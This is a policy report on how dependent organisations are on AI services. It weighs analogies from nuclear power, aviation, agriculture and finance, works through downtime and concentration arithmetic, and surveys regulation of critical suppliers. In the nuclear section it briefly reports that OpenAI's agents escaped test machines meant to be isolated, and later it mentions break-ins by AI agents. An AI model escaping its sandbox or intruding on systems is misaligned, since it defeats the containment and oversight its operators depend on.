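The comparison with oil is only partly useful. Buying from several suppliers protects an AI customer for the same reason it protected the British Navy, but an AI customer cannot store unused computing time as a navy stores oil. To find the useful part of a comparison, we can ask whether the same cause produces the same kind of loss in both fields, and whether the same remedy would work for the same reason.

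Similar stakes alone don't make a comparison useful. Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, compares AI to nuclear technology because both could do irreversible harm on a global scale, and says the likeness lies in the consequences rather than the physics. That may be a good reason to take AI seriously, but it doesn't tell anyone what to do, because most remedies act on causes. For example, a fire and a flood can both destroy a hospital, but pumping in water helps only against the fire.

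A comparison can also mislead when it rests only on a shared label. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) describes an "analogy trap", in which lawmakers put a new technology in an existing legal category and then apply that category's rules. US authorities treat Bitcoin as property when they tax it and as a commodity when they regulate trading. Likewise, one law treats AI as a product and another treats it as infrastructure. The paper proposes treating some AI systems as a new kind of actor in society, alongside people, states and companies. That is a much bigger step than the problem requires, since checking a comparison one cause at a time also avoids the trap.

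### Nuclear power and the emergency door

The nuclear industry has separate rules and experts for safety and security. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which publishes international nuclear standards, defines both in its 2022 glossary. Nuclear safety means achieving proper operating conditions, preventing accidents and limiting their consequences, to protect people and the environment from undue radiation risks. Nuclear security means preventing, detecting and responding to criminal or intentional unauthorised acts that involve radioactive material or the places that hold it.

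The IAEA's general usage looks like the intent-based definition, because security concerns intentional acts while safety concerns harm from radiation "whatever the cause", but the agency adds that there is no exact distinction between the two words. Its all-hazards word is therefore "safety", whereas NIST's is "security". A hospital that took its vocabulary from one and its procedures from the other would soon confuse its staff. The IAEA issued its glossary as an interim edition because some usage still needed reconciling. In 2023, two of its advisory groups recommended a single common glossary and a more integrated culture in the IAEA's *A Systems View of Nuclear Security and Nuclear Safety*.

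The two aims can conflict. A 2010 IAEA report explains that barriers meant to slow intruders can also slow workers who have to get out in an emergency. A door that opens freely from the inside lets those workers out, but it doesn't help an engineer who has to get in quickly to shut a valve. Guards may also take positions from which their gunfire could hit safety equipment. Other measures serve both aims, such as the steel and concrete around a reactor, which contain radiation and also keep attackers out.

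AI services face the same conflict because barriers against intruders sometimes block legitimate users too. Cloudflare's login service locked out legitimate users in June 2025 when it could no longer check their identities, and protection against hostile traffic prolonged an OpenAI outage in July 2026. The nuclear remedy should therefore work here too. *10 CFR 73, Physical Protection of Plants and Materials* summarises a US rule that requires reactor operators to assess possible harm to both safety and security before they change a plant's layout or security arrangements. A hospital could do the same before tightening its login rules. It might decide to keep an emergency account that works when the normal login fails and sets off an alarm whenever someone uses it, which discourages misuse without delaying doctors.

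The 2010 report also assumes that the acceptable risk is the same whether a release of radiation starts with an accident or an attack. That would be a sensible rule for AI. If a hospital would not accept a 1 percent yearly risk of losing its records to a thief, it should not accept a 5 percent risk of losing them to a burst pipe.

Nuclear containment is a much less helpful comparison. A thick wall works because radioactive material is physical and can't get through it. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI tested its agents on computers it meant to isolate, but the agents found a way out through software. It would be a mistake for an AI company to rely on one strong barrier, as if it were guarding uranium.

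### What Hatz learned from 43 works

Much of the writing that compares AI with nuclear technology is about weapons and treaties rather than power stations. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons about AI from the nuclear domain and sorts them into four problem areas: the early years of a transformative technology, international security, international institutions and agreements, and domestic safety regulation. The work on domestic regulation is the most relevant to accidental losses. It is fairly new, and Hatz finds it quite optimistic.

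Critics list many differences between nuclear weapons and AI. Nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology, while AI has uses across the economy. Inspectors can find uranium more easily than software. Governments controlled nuclear research from early on, whereas private companies lead in AI. AI also changes faster. After Hiroshima, people broadly agreed about the danger of nuclear weapons, but there is no such agreement about AI.

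Hatz accepts these differences but denies that they make the comparison useless. Her main finding is that writers use it for several purposes that don't need a close match. It gives them concepts, such as deterrence, for describing rivalry between states. It makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss, because statesmen once seriously considered international control of atomic energy. The differences can also help show what won't work.

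The many proposals for an "IAEA for AI" are a good example. Researchers who examined the idea saw that inspectors would struggle to monitor software, so some turned to chips, which are physical and come from few suppliers. But chips are harder to detect than uranium because they aren't radioactive, and once a developer has released a model's parameters, controls on the chips that trained it come too late. Hatz also cites Ord's work on the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs. Soviet spies stole its secrets despite heavy security. Ord therefore rejects plans to leave AI safety work until just before powerful AI arrives, because rivals would probably be too close behind to allow much time for it.

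Hatz makes a good case that a failed comparison can be instructive, provided someone has worked out why it fails. But her selection of works probably favours the nuclear comparison, because she left out those that made no explicit recommendations for AI. These may have included critics who thought the nuclear precedent was a distraction. Also, becoming easier to discuss doesn't make a proposal more likely to work.

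### Aviation: open investigations and fixed designs

In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates air accidents independently of the industry and its regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration, and publishes its findings in full. A separate system collects anonymous reports of problems without assigning blame. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) calls for something like both for AI.

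The comparison with aviation holds for incident reporting. An airline can repeat another airline's mistake if it never hears about that mistake, and so can an AI company or its customers. After the outages of 3 September 2026, customers could not find out whether Claude and Grok shared a building. They would have learned this from a full public report, just as every airline that flies with the same part learns about a problem from a crash report.

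The rules would need some changes, though. A report about ice on a wing rarely helps anyone bring down another aircraft, but a report about a software flaw could help attackers the same day, so investigators would have to hold back some details until the affected companies had fixed it. If Australia creates an offence of failing to prevent harm by AI, engineers may also be reluctant to report their own near misses unless the law protects them.

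Certification is much harder to copy. Regulators approve an aircraft type, and the manufacturer then builds many aircraft to that design. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues point out that this kind of testing assumes one can specify the risks in advance. It also assumes the product stays the same. A certificate issued for Claude Code in February 2026 would have been out of date by April, because Anthropic had changed the product.

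Aviation itself has trouble with products that change. Boeing made the 737 MAX by putting larger engines on its existing 737. The FAA certified it as a variant of the older aircraft, which saved airlines the cost of simulator training. The new engines affected how the aircraft handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down. MCAS was originally meant for rare situations, but Boeing expanded its powers during development and let it rely on a single sensor. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) reports that Boeing also argued that a similar system had worked well in a military tanker. Faulty sensor readings led MCAS to push down the noses of two airliners, which crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people.

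Groningen's doctors could face a small version of this problem when Microsoft retires GPT-4o. If Epic relied on the old test results for the replacement model, it would be doing roughly what Boeing did with the tanker.

Barkett and colleagues see a wider pattern, which the sociologist Diane Vaughan called the normalisation of deviance. Before the space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart in 1986, engineers had repeatedly found damage to the rubber seals in its booster rockets. Each flight that returned safely made the damage seem more acceptable. Barkett and colleagues think AI companies are drifting in the same way, but admit that their evidence is also consistent with companies that are learning as they go. They suggest that a company is probably drifting if it mostly loosens its safety policy after a rival's release, and probably learning if it mostly revises the policy after new safety findings.

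They also acknowledge that engineers can inspect a rubber seal and measure the damage, while faults in AI systems are often more diffuse. The symptoms of Anthropic's 2025 compiler bug could change when engineers turned on debugging tools, which would have made it hard for any crash investigator to diagnose.

### Crops and software updates

In 1970 a fungal disease called southern corn leaf blight destroyed about 15 percent of the maize crop in the United States. Farmers had bought their seed from competing companies, but at least 80 percent of the crop shared one inherited trait that made its male flowers sterile, which saved seed companies the work of removing them by hand. The trait also made the plants susceptible to the blight.

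Two rival AI services that both depend on Cloudflare are vulnerable for the same reason. Customers think they have variety because they see different brands, but a hidden part is identical. Varying that part is a good remedy in both fields, because whatever destroys one version may leave another unharmed.

People can repair a shared weakness faster in software than in maize. Seed companies had to grow new seed before farmers could plant it, which took months even with winter crops in warmer places. A software company can send a patch to every customer within hours. If ten hospitals run the same program, one patch protects all ten, whereas ten different programs may need ten patches from ten companies, some of them slow. Uniformity therefore makes software easier to repair, an advantage it hardly has in maize. This doesn't apply to the mistakes that models share because of similar training,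 which nobody can patch quickly.

A bad patch can spread just as fast. In one case that Kroll and colleagues mention, a badly formatted update to a security program stopped computers around the world and disrupted transport and financial markets. This was the CrowdStrike failure of July 2024, which Microsoft estimated affected 8.5 million Windows machines. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but people had to repair many of the machines by hand.

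The usual precaution is to try a patch on a few machines first, but if attackers are already using the flaw, they can break into the other machines during the trial. Suppose a company has a million machines to patch, and attackers break into 0.1 percent of the unpatched ones every hour. Suppose also that one patch in 500 is bad and stops every machine it reaches. If the company sends the patch to every machine at once, it will stop 2,000 on average (1,000,000 ÷ 500). If it first tries the patch on 10,000 machines for an hour, and the trial always reveals a bad patch, it will stop only 20 on average, but attackers will break into about 990 of the others. That total of 1,010 is better than 2,000 if a break-in and a stopped machine are equally bad. But a three-hour trial would allow nearly 3,000 break-ins, which is worse than no trial.

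If a fault is accidental and nobody is exploiting it, the company has no break-ins to count and can wait much longer, so here too it helps to know whether there is an attacker.

### Finance without a central bank

Trouble spreads between banks because they lend to each other and own similar assets. Suppose a bank has taken $100 million in deposits, keeps $10 million in cash and has lent out the rest in loans that take years to be repaid. If depositors ask for $20 million in one day, the bank is $10 million short and has to sell loans in a hurry. If buyers pay only 80 cents on the dollar, it has to sell $12.5 million of loans and loses $2.5 million. Other banks that hold similar loans now look weaker, so their depositors may withdraw money too.

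The comparison is almost literally true of AI's financing, since a chipmaker that guarantees an AI company's rent can get into trouble when the AI company does. It is weaker for AI services. Users who leave a failed chatbot could overload its rivals, but there is little evidence that this has happened.

The lesson of Silicon Valley Bank carries over more easily. Kroll and colleagues report that its risk department ran a test showing that a rise in interest rates would hurt the bank's bond holdings, then changed the assumptions in its model. About two and a half years later, after rates had risen, the bank sold bonds at a loss, which set off the run that destroyed it. An AI company could make the same mistake by rewriting a safety test that its model had failed. An outside examiner would help in either case, because they have less to gain from a good result.

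The rescue that followed has no counterpart in AI. In March 2023 the US central bank, the Federal Reserve, offered to lend other banks the full face value of their bonds, even if the market price had fallen, so they no longer had to sell at a loss. The Federal Reserve could do this because it can create dollars. The offer also reassured depositors, who have less reason to withdraw their money when they trust that it is there.

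Nobody can create 10,000 GPUs in an afternoon. A government could order a cloud company to hand over some of its machines, but that would take them from another customer. Reassurance also helps less in an AI outage than in a bank run, because a doctor needs a discharge letter whether or not other doctors are worried. It might help more in a chip shortage, where some companies may order extra because they fear chips will run out.

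### Are some accidents unavoidable?

All these remedies assume that people can prevent most failures if they learn the right lessons. The sociologist Perrow (1984) argued in *Normal Accidents* that in some systems they can't. He developed the idea after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant.

A *Book Review* of Perrow's work describes how that accident began. A small leak, perhaps a cup of water, probably caused a false signal that stopped two cooling pumps. Emergency pumps started, but somebody had closed their valves during maintenance two days earlier, and a repair tag hid one of the two lights that would have shown this. A relief valve then opened, as it should have, but failed to close again. The control room light showed only that the valve had received the command to close. All this took 13 seconds. The relief valve stayed open for 140 minutes, and the reactor lost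 about a third of its coolant.

Perrow blamed two features of the system. Interactive complexity means separate small failures can combine in ways nobody expected. Tight coupling means each part quickly affects the others, leaving people little time to work out what is happening. He thought serious accidents are "normal" in a system with both, meaning built in rather than frequent. Extra safeguards may not help, because they add complexity. AWS's October 2025 failure fits this well, since it could not have happened without the spare copies of a program that AWS ran for reliability.

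Other researchers replied by studying organisations that seemed to do dangerous work with very few accidents, such as air traffic control and aircraft carriers. They called these high-reliability organisations. Such organisations pay close attention to small failures, distrust simple explanations and, in a crisis, let the people who know the equipment best make decisions. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) recommends similar habits to AI researchers.

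*Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2009) criticized both sides. Perrow classed nuclear weapons and aircraft among the most dangerous systems, yet no nuclear weapon had ever gone off by accident, and airliners had a very good safety record. He put manufacturing in the safest group, although oil refineries and chemical plants have many accidents. Perrow admitted that he might have judged how tightly coupled a system was partly from how often it failed, which would make his argument circular.

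The reply to Perrow has a similar weakness. Leveson and colleagues argue that air traffic control is safe largely because its designers made it loosely coupled. The designers divided the sky into sectors, limited what passes between them and kept aircraft far enough apart that a controller has time to correct a mistake. Air traffic control therefore doesn't show that good habits can make a tightly coupled system safe. Leveson and colleagues conclude that the risk depends on the particular design, and that engineers can often choose a more loosely coupled one if they accept some loss of efficiency.

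That conclusion is more useful for AI than either of the theories it criticises. A discharge letter can wait an hour, so a hospital has time to notice a fault and work around it. If the hospital connected the same model directly to its pharmacy, so that each draft released medicines at once, it would save time, but errors that are now harmless would become dangerous.

In *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, Sharma and Pursiainen (2026) apply the idea of normal accidents to AI in critical infrastructure, such as power grids and water systems. They expect small AI failures to spread through these networks, particularly through electricity and communications, and propose four levels of human control. AI may act alone where people are too slow, for example when a grid has to balance its load within milliseconds. In steady operation, a person watches and can take over. When AI helps restore service after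 a failure, a person has to approve each important step. In a crisis, people set the goals and limits.

Sharma and Pursiainen based their proposal on existing research and technical standards and did not test it in a working control room. Its weakest level is probably the one where a person only watches. Kroll and colleagues cite evidence that people who supervise a machine become complacent and lose track of what it is doing. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a woman in Arizona, and video showed that the safety driver had not been in a good position to stop it. *The Missing Variable* (2025) describes a case in which a minor sensor fault affects an AI system's output, the operator has slight doubts about it, and a critical warning goes unheeded. Perrow described this kind of combination, in which either problem might be harmless alone. Sharma and Pursiainen recommend practice in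 simulators, which should help, but a supervisor also needs enough time to act, and that depends on how tightly the engineers have coupled the system.

| Field | What carries over | What does not | Error if one ignores the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | Checking each change for its effect on both accidents and attacks | Walls around physical material | Trusting one barrier to contain software |
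| Aviation | Independent investigations and no-fault reporting | Certifying a design that rarely changes | Relying on old tests after the model has changed |
| Crops | Variety in the parts that rivals share | Waiting months for a replacement | Paying for variety where a patch would do, or sending an untested patch everywhere |
| Finance | Tracing how one firm's trouble reaches others | A central bank that can create what is missing | Expecting someone to supply chips in an emergency |

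## How can dependence be measured and reduced?

Users of an AI service have to arrange fallbacks in advance, because nobody can create spare chips on the day it fails. They first need to know what they depend on, and a list of the companies they pay is a poor guide to these dependencies.

### Working backwards from the letter

A dependency map starts from a job that must get done. At the Groningen hospital, the job is to get a correct discharge letter to the patient's next doctor. The letter needs either an AI draft or a doctor with time to write without one. The draft depends on everything from Epic's software to the electricity that runs Microsoft's cloud. Whoever draws the map keeps asking what would stop each item until they reach something the hospital can't influence, such as the national grid. For each item, they write down who runs it, how long the hospital could manage without it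 and what could replace it. Then they do the same for every fallback, because anything that appears on both maps can stop the usual process and its fallback together.

A map of an AI system's dependencies can easily omit the information the system uses. *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI risks in critical infrastructure, counts data sources, software libraries and update channels as parts of the AI supply chain. In its example, a power company's AI assistant consults manuals and suppliers' notices. An attacker tampers with one of these sources, the assistant recommends an unsafe action, and other tools reuse the false information. Even without an attacker, an out-of-date manual could mislead the assistant in the same way.

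AI may also be hidden in a supplier's work. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) issued guidance on AI in October 2026, and Mondaq's *UK FCA Guidance On AI In Financial Services* (2026) advises firms to map both their own AI and the AI their service providers depend on. But in a survey reported in CFOtech UK's *Financial firms risk disruption by neglecting supplier exit plans* (2025), almost 80 percent of financial firms had not checked whether their technology vendors could cope with the failure of an essential supplier. Escode, which helped run the survey, sells protection against such failures, so it had an interest in finding a problem.

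### Five parts that each work 99.9 percent of the time

Suppose a draft needs five things: the hospital's network, Epic's software, Microsoft's login service, Microsoft's cloud and the model. Each works 99.9 percent of the time, which means it is down for about nine hours a year. If they fail independently, the share of time when all five are working is

0.999⁵ ≈ 0.995

Drafts are therefore available about 99.5 percent of the time, which leaves doctors without them for roughly 44 hours a year, even though every supplier can truthfully advertise 99.9 percent availability.

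A second model that takes over instantly would reduce this downtime only to about 35 hours, because the drafts would still need the other four parts. A fallback helps more if it relies on fewer of those parts. Doctors who write the letters themselves need only the network and Epic, to read the notes, so this fallback cuts the time when nobody can produce a letter to about 17.5 hours. To reduce it further, the hospital would need a copy of recent notes that doctors can read when Epic is down.

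Shared causes reduce total downtime in this calculation, unlike in the beta-factor calculation for backup providers. If one event stops all five parts at once, their outages overlap and the total falls, approaching nine hours if the parts always fail together. Shared causes are harmful when one part is supposed to replace another, but in a chain any single failure already stops the work.

An annual total also doesn't show how long each outage lasts. Forty-four one-hour outages would delay some letters slightly, while a single 44-hour outage could leave hundreds of patients at home without one. The hospital should also measure how long it takes to notice a failure, switch to the fallback and catch up. Thapa and colleagues recommend a related measure, the time between detecting a problem and containing it, but neither measure captures errors that nobody notices.

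### When three suppliers count as fewer than two

Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which squares each supplier's share and adds up the results. A customer with one supplier scores 1. A customer who divides its work equally among three scores

(1/3)² + (1/3)² + (1/3)² ≈ 0.33

If two of the three run on the same cloud, the customer really has two clouds, one with two thirds of the work and the other with one third. The score for clouds is

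(2/3)² + (1/3)² ≈ 0.56

Dividing 1 by the score gives the number of equal-sized suppliers that would produce the same score. The customer has three suppliers when counted by the names on its invoices, but only 1.8 when counted by cloud provider. If all three used the same login service, the score for logins would be 1. It makes sense to calculate the index separately for each layer and focus most on the layer with the highest score.

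The index ignores how reliable the suppliers are and how easily the customer could replace them. Its result also depends on what the shares measure. If they measure spending, the index can understate dependence on a supplier that receives 2 percent of a hospital's AI budget but does the only job that can't be delayed.

The best recent figures on concentration come from the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey it carried out with the FCA. Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026) reports that the three largest cloud and computing suppliers accounted for 79 percent of the relationships that firms reported, and the three largest sellers of direct access to models accounted for 54 percent. The figures in the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) were 73 and 44 percent.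 Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) warns that the firms and the scope of the questions changed between the surveys, so some of the increase may not be real.

Competing models can run on the same cloud, so the lower concentration these figures show for models than for clouds may be misleading. Counting relationships also gives a fraud detection system the same weight as one that tidies up emails.

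### What each fallback covers

| Measure | Faults | Shortages | Withdrawal | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second provider, tested on real tasks | Helps if it shares little with the first | Helps only with reserved capacity | Helps unless one order covers both | Keeps work going, but another company holds the data |
| Smaller local model | Helps with faults outside the building | Helps if the hardware is already there | Helps if the owner has the right to keep using it | Keeps data in-house, but the owner has to protect it |
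| Queues and retry limits | Help with short outages | Spread demand over quieter hours | Don't help | Help a little against floods of requests |
| Manual work | Helps if staff can still read the records | Helps, but slowly | Helps | Helps even when nobody trusts the computers |
| Contracts | Can provide information and compensation | Can give priority | Can require notice, but can't override a government | Can require the provider to report and assist |

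Testing a second provider's model takes a larger trial than a hospital might expect. Suppose the replacement model makes a dangerous omission in one letter out of 100. A trial of 50 letters has about a 60 percent chance of containing no such letter, so the hospital could easily conclude that the model was safe. With 300 letters, the chance of missing the problem falls to about 5 percent, provided the doctors who check them recognise the omission. TechTarget's *Anthropic models' foreign national ban exposes AI dependency risks* recommends "hot-swappable" models, which software can exchange without stopping work, but checking the letters would still take just as long.

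An organisation can keep a backup tested by using it every day. Form3, a British payments company, runs its service on several clouds at once. Form3's chief legal officer says in The Paypers' *HM Treasury names five new UK CTPs* that this design keeps payments moving when one cloud has trouble. This is the company's own description, not a measured result. Still, the approach has a clear advantage over a standby system because staff soon notice if a cloud that handles real payments stops working. A hospital could similarly send a tenth of its drafts to its second provider.

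The backup also has to be big enough. Fedwire, the Federal Reserve's system for large payments, carried an average of 886,695 transfers a day in the first quarter of 2026. Mueller (2026), in *Threats to US payment rails helped trigger Bessent’s AI worries*, reports that private alternatives exist but couldn't handle all the transactions if Fedwire stopped. Hospitals could face a similar shortfall if several of them counted on the same spare capacity at the same AI provider, and no hospital would see the problem on a map of its own dependencies.

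**A smaller local model** avoids that competition, provided the hospital has already bought the machines. India's central bank tells banks to consider whether they could bring outsourced work back in-house in an emergency. Viswanathan and Wadehra argue in *Building Resilience In The Age Of Export-Controlled AI* that this isn't feasible for most banks' AI, because they haven't bought the necessary computers and only license the model. A small open-weight model reduces both problems, since it needs less computing power and the hospital can keep its own copy. It may write good enough letters for patients who stayed one night but not for those who spent two months in intensive care, so the hospital has to decide beforehand which letters doctors will write themselves.

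**Queues and retry limits** cost much less than either. Suppose a doctor's request passes through three programs, each of which makes up to three attempts. One click can produce 27 attempts (3 × 3 × 3) on a service that is already failing. Engineers can let only one of the programs retry and make it wait longer after each failure, for example one second, then two, then four. They add a random delay so that thousands of computers don't all retry at the same moment. They can also cap retries at, for example, 10 percent of normal traffic, so that 1,000 new requests a second produce at most 1,100 attempts.

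A queue stores requests until the service can answer them. If doctors ask for 20 drafts an hour and the service is down for two hours, 40 requests will be waiting. If the service can then produce 30 drafts an hour, it needs another four hours to catch up, because new requests keep arriving. A queue therefore suits only work that can wait. The software should also reread the notes when each request's turn comes, because a doctor may have changed a prescription since the request was made.

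**Contracts** can give a customer information about shared dependencies that it could not discover alone. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises British banks, expects contracts for important outsourced services to cover data security, audit rights, subcontractors, continuity and exit (PRA, 2026). But a contract cannot do the work of a failed service, such as writing discharge letters, and compensation arrives after the harm. Viswanathan and Wadehra also point out that AI contracts typically make an exception for orders from a regulator, so Anthropic's customers would probably have had little claim against the company when the US government's directive cut them off in June.

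Even so, 81 percent of financial firms in the British survey relied on suppliers' assurances and contracts for the outside AI systems that matter most to them, Legal 500 reports. Only 24 percent said they relied on a deep technical understanding of outside systems, compared with 77 percent for systems they had built. Many described their cloud suppliers as highly critical and difficult to replace, yet only a minority had tested a plan for leaving them.

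Recent outages offer some evidence about dependence in finance. CNA's *AI companies will likely come under EU financial supervision, regulators say* reports that a Google Cloud outage in October 2026 affected several European firms for hours. Any fallbacks those firms had evidently did not prevent the disruption. But firms whose fallbacks worked are less likely to make the news, so the report doesn't show how often fallbacks succeed. Drills could give a better estimate. UK Finance, the industry's trade body, says the Bank of England is considering AI scenarios for its resilience tests, particularly those where many firms lose service at once.

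### Can people still do the work?

Manual work is the only fallback in the table that needs no AI, but people can lose skills they don't use. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors spot adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancer. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of colonoscopies before the AI was introduced, and in 22.4 percent of those they did without AI afterwards. The doctors were experienced, and the two periods covered only about six months in total.

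The researchers did not assign doctors or patients at random, so a change in the patients or a heavier workload could explain some of the drop. If the AI did cause it, the doctors probably still knew how to do a colonoscopy but may have become less attentive because they were used to a computer pointing things out.

Research on pilots also suggests that some skills last better than others. For *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots could mostly still control the aircraft and read its instruments, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding what to do next and recognising a failed instrument. Doctors who rely on AI drafts may similarly get worse at deciding what the next doctor needs to know.

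People also need to know the procedure. *Implications of electronic health record downtime* (Larsen, Fong and colleagues, 2018) found 76 reports of safety problems that occurred while a hospital's electronic records were unavailable. In 35 of them, staff had no procedure for the outage or did not follow it. Only 21 indicated that staff had carried out the procedure successfully. Staff file such reports when something goes wrong, so the true success rate was probably higher. These outages also affected whole record systems, and losing only the AI drafts should be much easier to manage.

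Regular practice without AI need not take much time. About 152 patients a day left the Groningen hospital during Mehri and colleagues' study. If every patient got a letter, and each letter took 59 seconds longer to write without AI, as in the Kyoto trial, one day a month without the tool would add about two and a half hours of doctors' work across the hospital. At the less favourable end of the trial's confidence interval, it would add about six and a half hours. A day a month may be enough for doctors who already know how to write a good letter, but junior doctors, who are still learning, would need more.

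### Protections that get in each other's way

A second provider makes an outage less likely but gives thieves another place to steal patient records from. If each provider has a 1 percent chance of a serious breach each year, and the breaches are independent, a hospital using two has almost a 2 percent chance that at least one will leak data. The hospital could keep the second account empty until an emergency, or test it only with invented patients. Either option would protect privacy but make the trial less realistic. Invented notes, for example, are likely to be tidier than real ones.

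Security updates create a similar conflict. The Bank of England expects AI to force financial firms to update their software more often, and warns that updates can disrupt services, according to Cyprus Mail's *BoE warns of financial risks from AI-related tech bets* (2026). Suppose one update in 500 stops the service. A firm that installs 12 updates a year has a 2.4 percent chance of at least one such outage that year, while a firm that installs 52 has a 9.9 percent chance.

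A backup system can reduce that danger if the firm updates it a day after the main system. If the update is bad, the backup still works, although its security hole stays open for another day. In December 2026, Denis Beau of the Bank of France suggested that regulators might eventually set deadlines for installing security updates, CNA reports. A deadline of a few days would let firms wait a day before updating the backup, but a one-hour deadline might not.

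Banks also have to decide how separate a backup should be. The Bank of England is encouraging the largest ones to examine "bare metal" recovery, which Cyprus Mail's *BoE warns banks to prepare for AI-enabled cyber breaches* (2026) describes as systems entirely independent of a bank's main technology. Attackers who paralyse the main system should be unable to reach such a backup, but it also won't automatically receive the latest account balances. Copying them every minute may bring across an intruder's changes, while a bank that copies them once a day could lose a day's transactions. Keeping several older copies helps because staff can restore one from before the break-in, once they know when it happened.

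A provider may deliberately shut down a service to limit an attack. UK Finance notes that a precautionary shutdown of a shared service could disrupt many firms at once. Whether a shutdown is worthwhile depends partly on what customers can do without the service, which the provider may not know. Customers could tell the provider beforehand how long they can manage without it.

### Which suppliers do regulators supervise?

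Financial regulators have gone furthest in treating outside suppliers as a distinct source of risk. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, sets rules for how banks, insurers and other financial firms manage technology risks, test their systems, report incidents and deal with suppliers. It also lets the EU's three financial supervisory authorities designate a supplier as critical and oversee it directly.

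To choose the suppliers, the authorities first collected the registers in which financial firms record their technology contracts, as ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) explains. Combining the registers lets the authorities see when many banks depend on the same supplier, which no bank could see from its own register. The authorities also consider whether a supplier supports essential activities and how easily firms could replace it. In November 2025 they designated 19 companies. Morgan Lewis' *DORA* (2025) lists cloud companies, data centre operators, network providers and specialists in financial technology among them.

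The overseers can demand information, inspect a designated company and issue recommendations, with financial penalties in some circumstances, according to Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026). The banks remain responsible for their own contracts and continuity plans.

Britain has a similar regime for "critical third parties", but the Treasury makes the designations. In April 2026 the chair of parliament's Treasury Committee complained that these powers were "sitting unused" (CNA, *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system*). The first four designations, of Microsoft, Google Cloud, AWS and Oracle, took effect on 13 July. On 17 November the Treasury added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3, bringing the total to nine (Wraight, 2026, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third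 parties*). The Bank of England, the PRA and the FCA can assess these companies' resilience and make rules for them. Their oversight covers only the services on which the financial system depends (UK government, *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers*).

By early December 2026, neither list included a company that specialises in AI models, such as OpenAI or Anthropic. Some listed companies do sell access to models, including Microsoft, Google and AWS. A British bank that uses an OpenAI model through Microsoft's cloud therefore has a supervised company in its supply chain, although the supervision may not extend to the model.

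This gap will probably close in the EU. Marc Andries, who helps direct oversight under DORA, said in December that AI companies were likely to meet the criteria and were interested in joining, but he gave no timetable. Patricia Dunne of Ireland's central bank expected an AI company to be on the list "sooner rather than later". Direct oversight could help customers learn what rival providers have in common, which they can rarely find out themselves. Banks would still have to arrange a second model and train staff to work without AI.

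Both regimes exist to protect finance, so Groningen's doctors can benefit only indirectly, if Microsoft improves a service that hospitals and banks both use. A proposal in the United States would treat AI as important to every sector. In August 2026 the policy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) urged the president to designate AI as a critical infrastructure sector, alongside energy, communications and others. The definition of critical infrastructure in US law doesn't require an attacker. It covers systems so vital that their incapacity or destruction would have a debilitating effect on national security, the economy, or public health or safety.

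ARI applies a four-part test for designating a sector, proposed by the federal Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. The assets must form a coherent sector with a common function, their disruption must be debilitating, existing rules must be inadequate, and the sector must benefit from the coordination that designation brings. ARI would include model developers, data centres, chip design and manufacturing, and the platforms that deliver models to users. It would also include power and communications equipment built specifically for AI computing.

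The proposal's weakest point is the claim that a disruption would be debilitating. Much of ARI's evidence shows how widely people use AI. In a 2024 survey, 64 percent of federal employees used it at least several times a week. But heavy use doesn't make a system vital in Cherp and Jewell's sense. ARI could make a stronger case by showing which public services have already abandoned their fallbacks.

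ARI's argument about coordination is more convincing. Designation would let the government name a lead agency, decide which companies belong to the sector and set up ways for them to share information. With that information, the companies could together draw the kind of map that no single company has. ARI also wants Congress to give the executive branch power to set minimum security standards. ARI's list of threats puts attacks first, so standards based on it could protect models from theft but still leave a hospital without a tested replacement when the model it uses is retired.

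## What is gained and lost by widening the meaning of security?

If the US government designates AI as critical infrastructure, officials will have to decide whether its standards should cover only theft and sabotage or also floods, shortages and retired models. Their choice will affect who does the work, how they spend their money and what they tell the public.

One advantage of a wide definition is that it makes somebody responsible for every kind of loss. Suppose a hospital's security team deals with intruders, its computer department with faults and its purchasing department with contracts. When a provider retires the model that drafts discharge letters, each department may reasonably think that testing a replacement is someone else's job. Under the all-hazards definition, one manager would be responsible for keeping the letters going, whatever threatened to stop them.

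That manager could also act before anyone knew the cause. In late November 2026 a cyberattack disrupted Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, and the government took some services offline. WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* reports that on 30 November the authorities still did not know who was behind it. After that summer's break-ins by AI agents, even a confirmed intrusion doesn't prove that a person ordered it. People who claim benefits need the services back whether or not someone did.

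A single manager can also compare different uses of the same money. Suppose a hospital has €50,000 to spend. Better intrusion alarms would cut the yearly chance of a €2 million data theft from 5 percent to 4 percent, which saves €20,000 a year on average. Testing a second model would cut the yearly chance of a €300,000 disruption from 25 percent to 5 percent, which saves €60,000. The hospital should test the model first. After that, removing the rest of the disruption risk would save only €15,000 a year, so the alarms become the better purchase.

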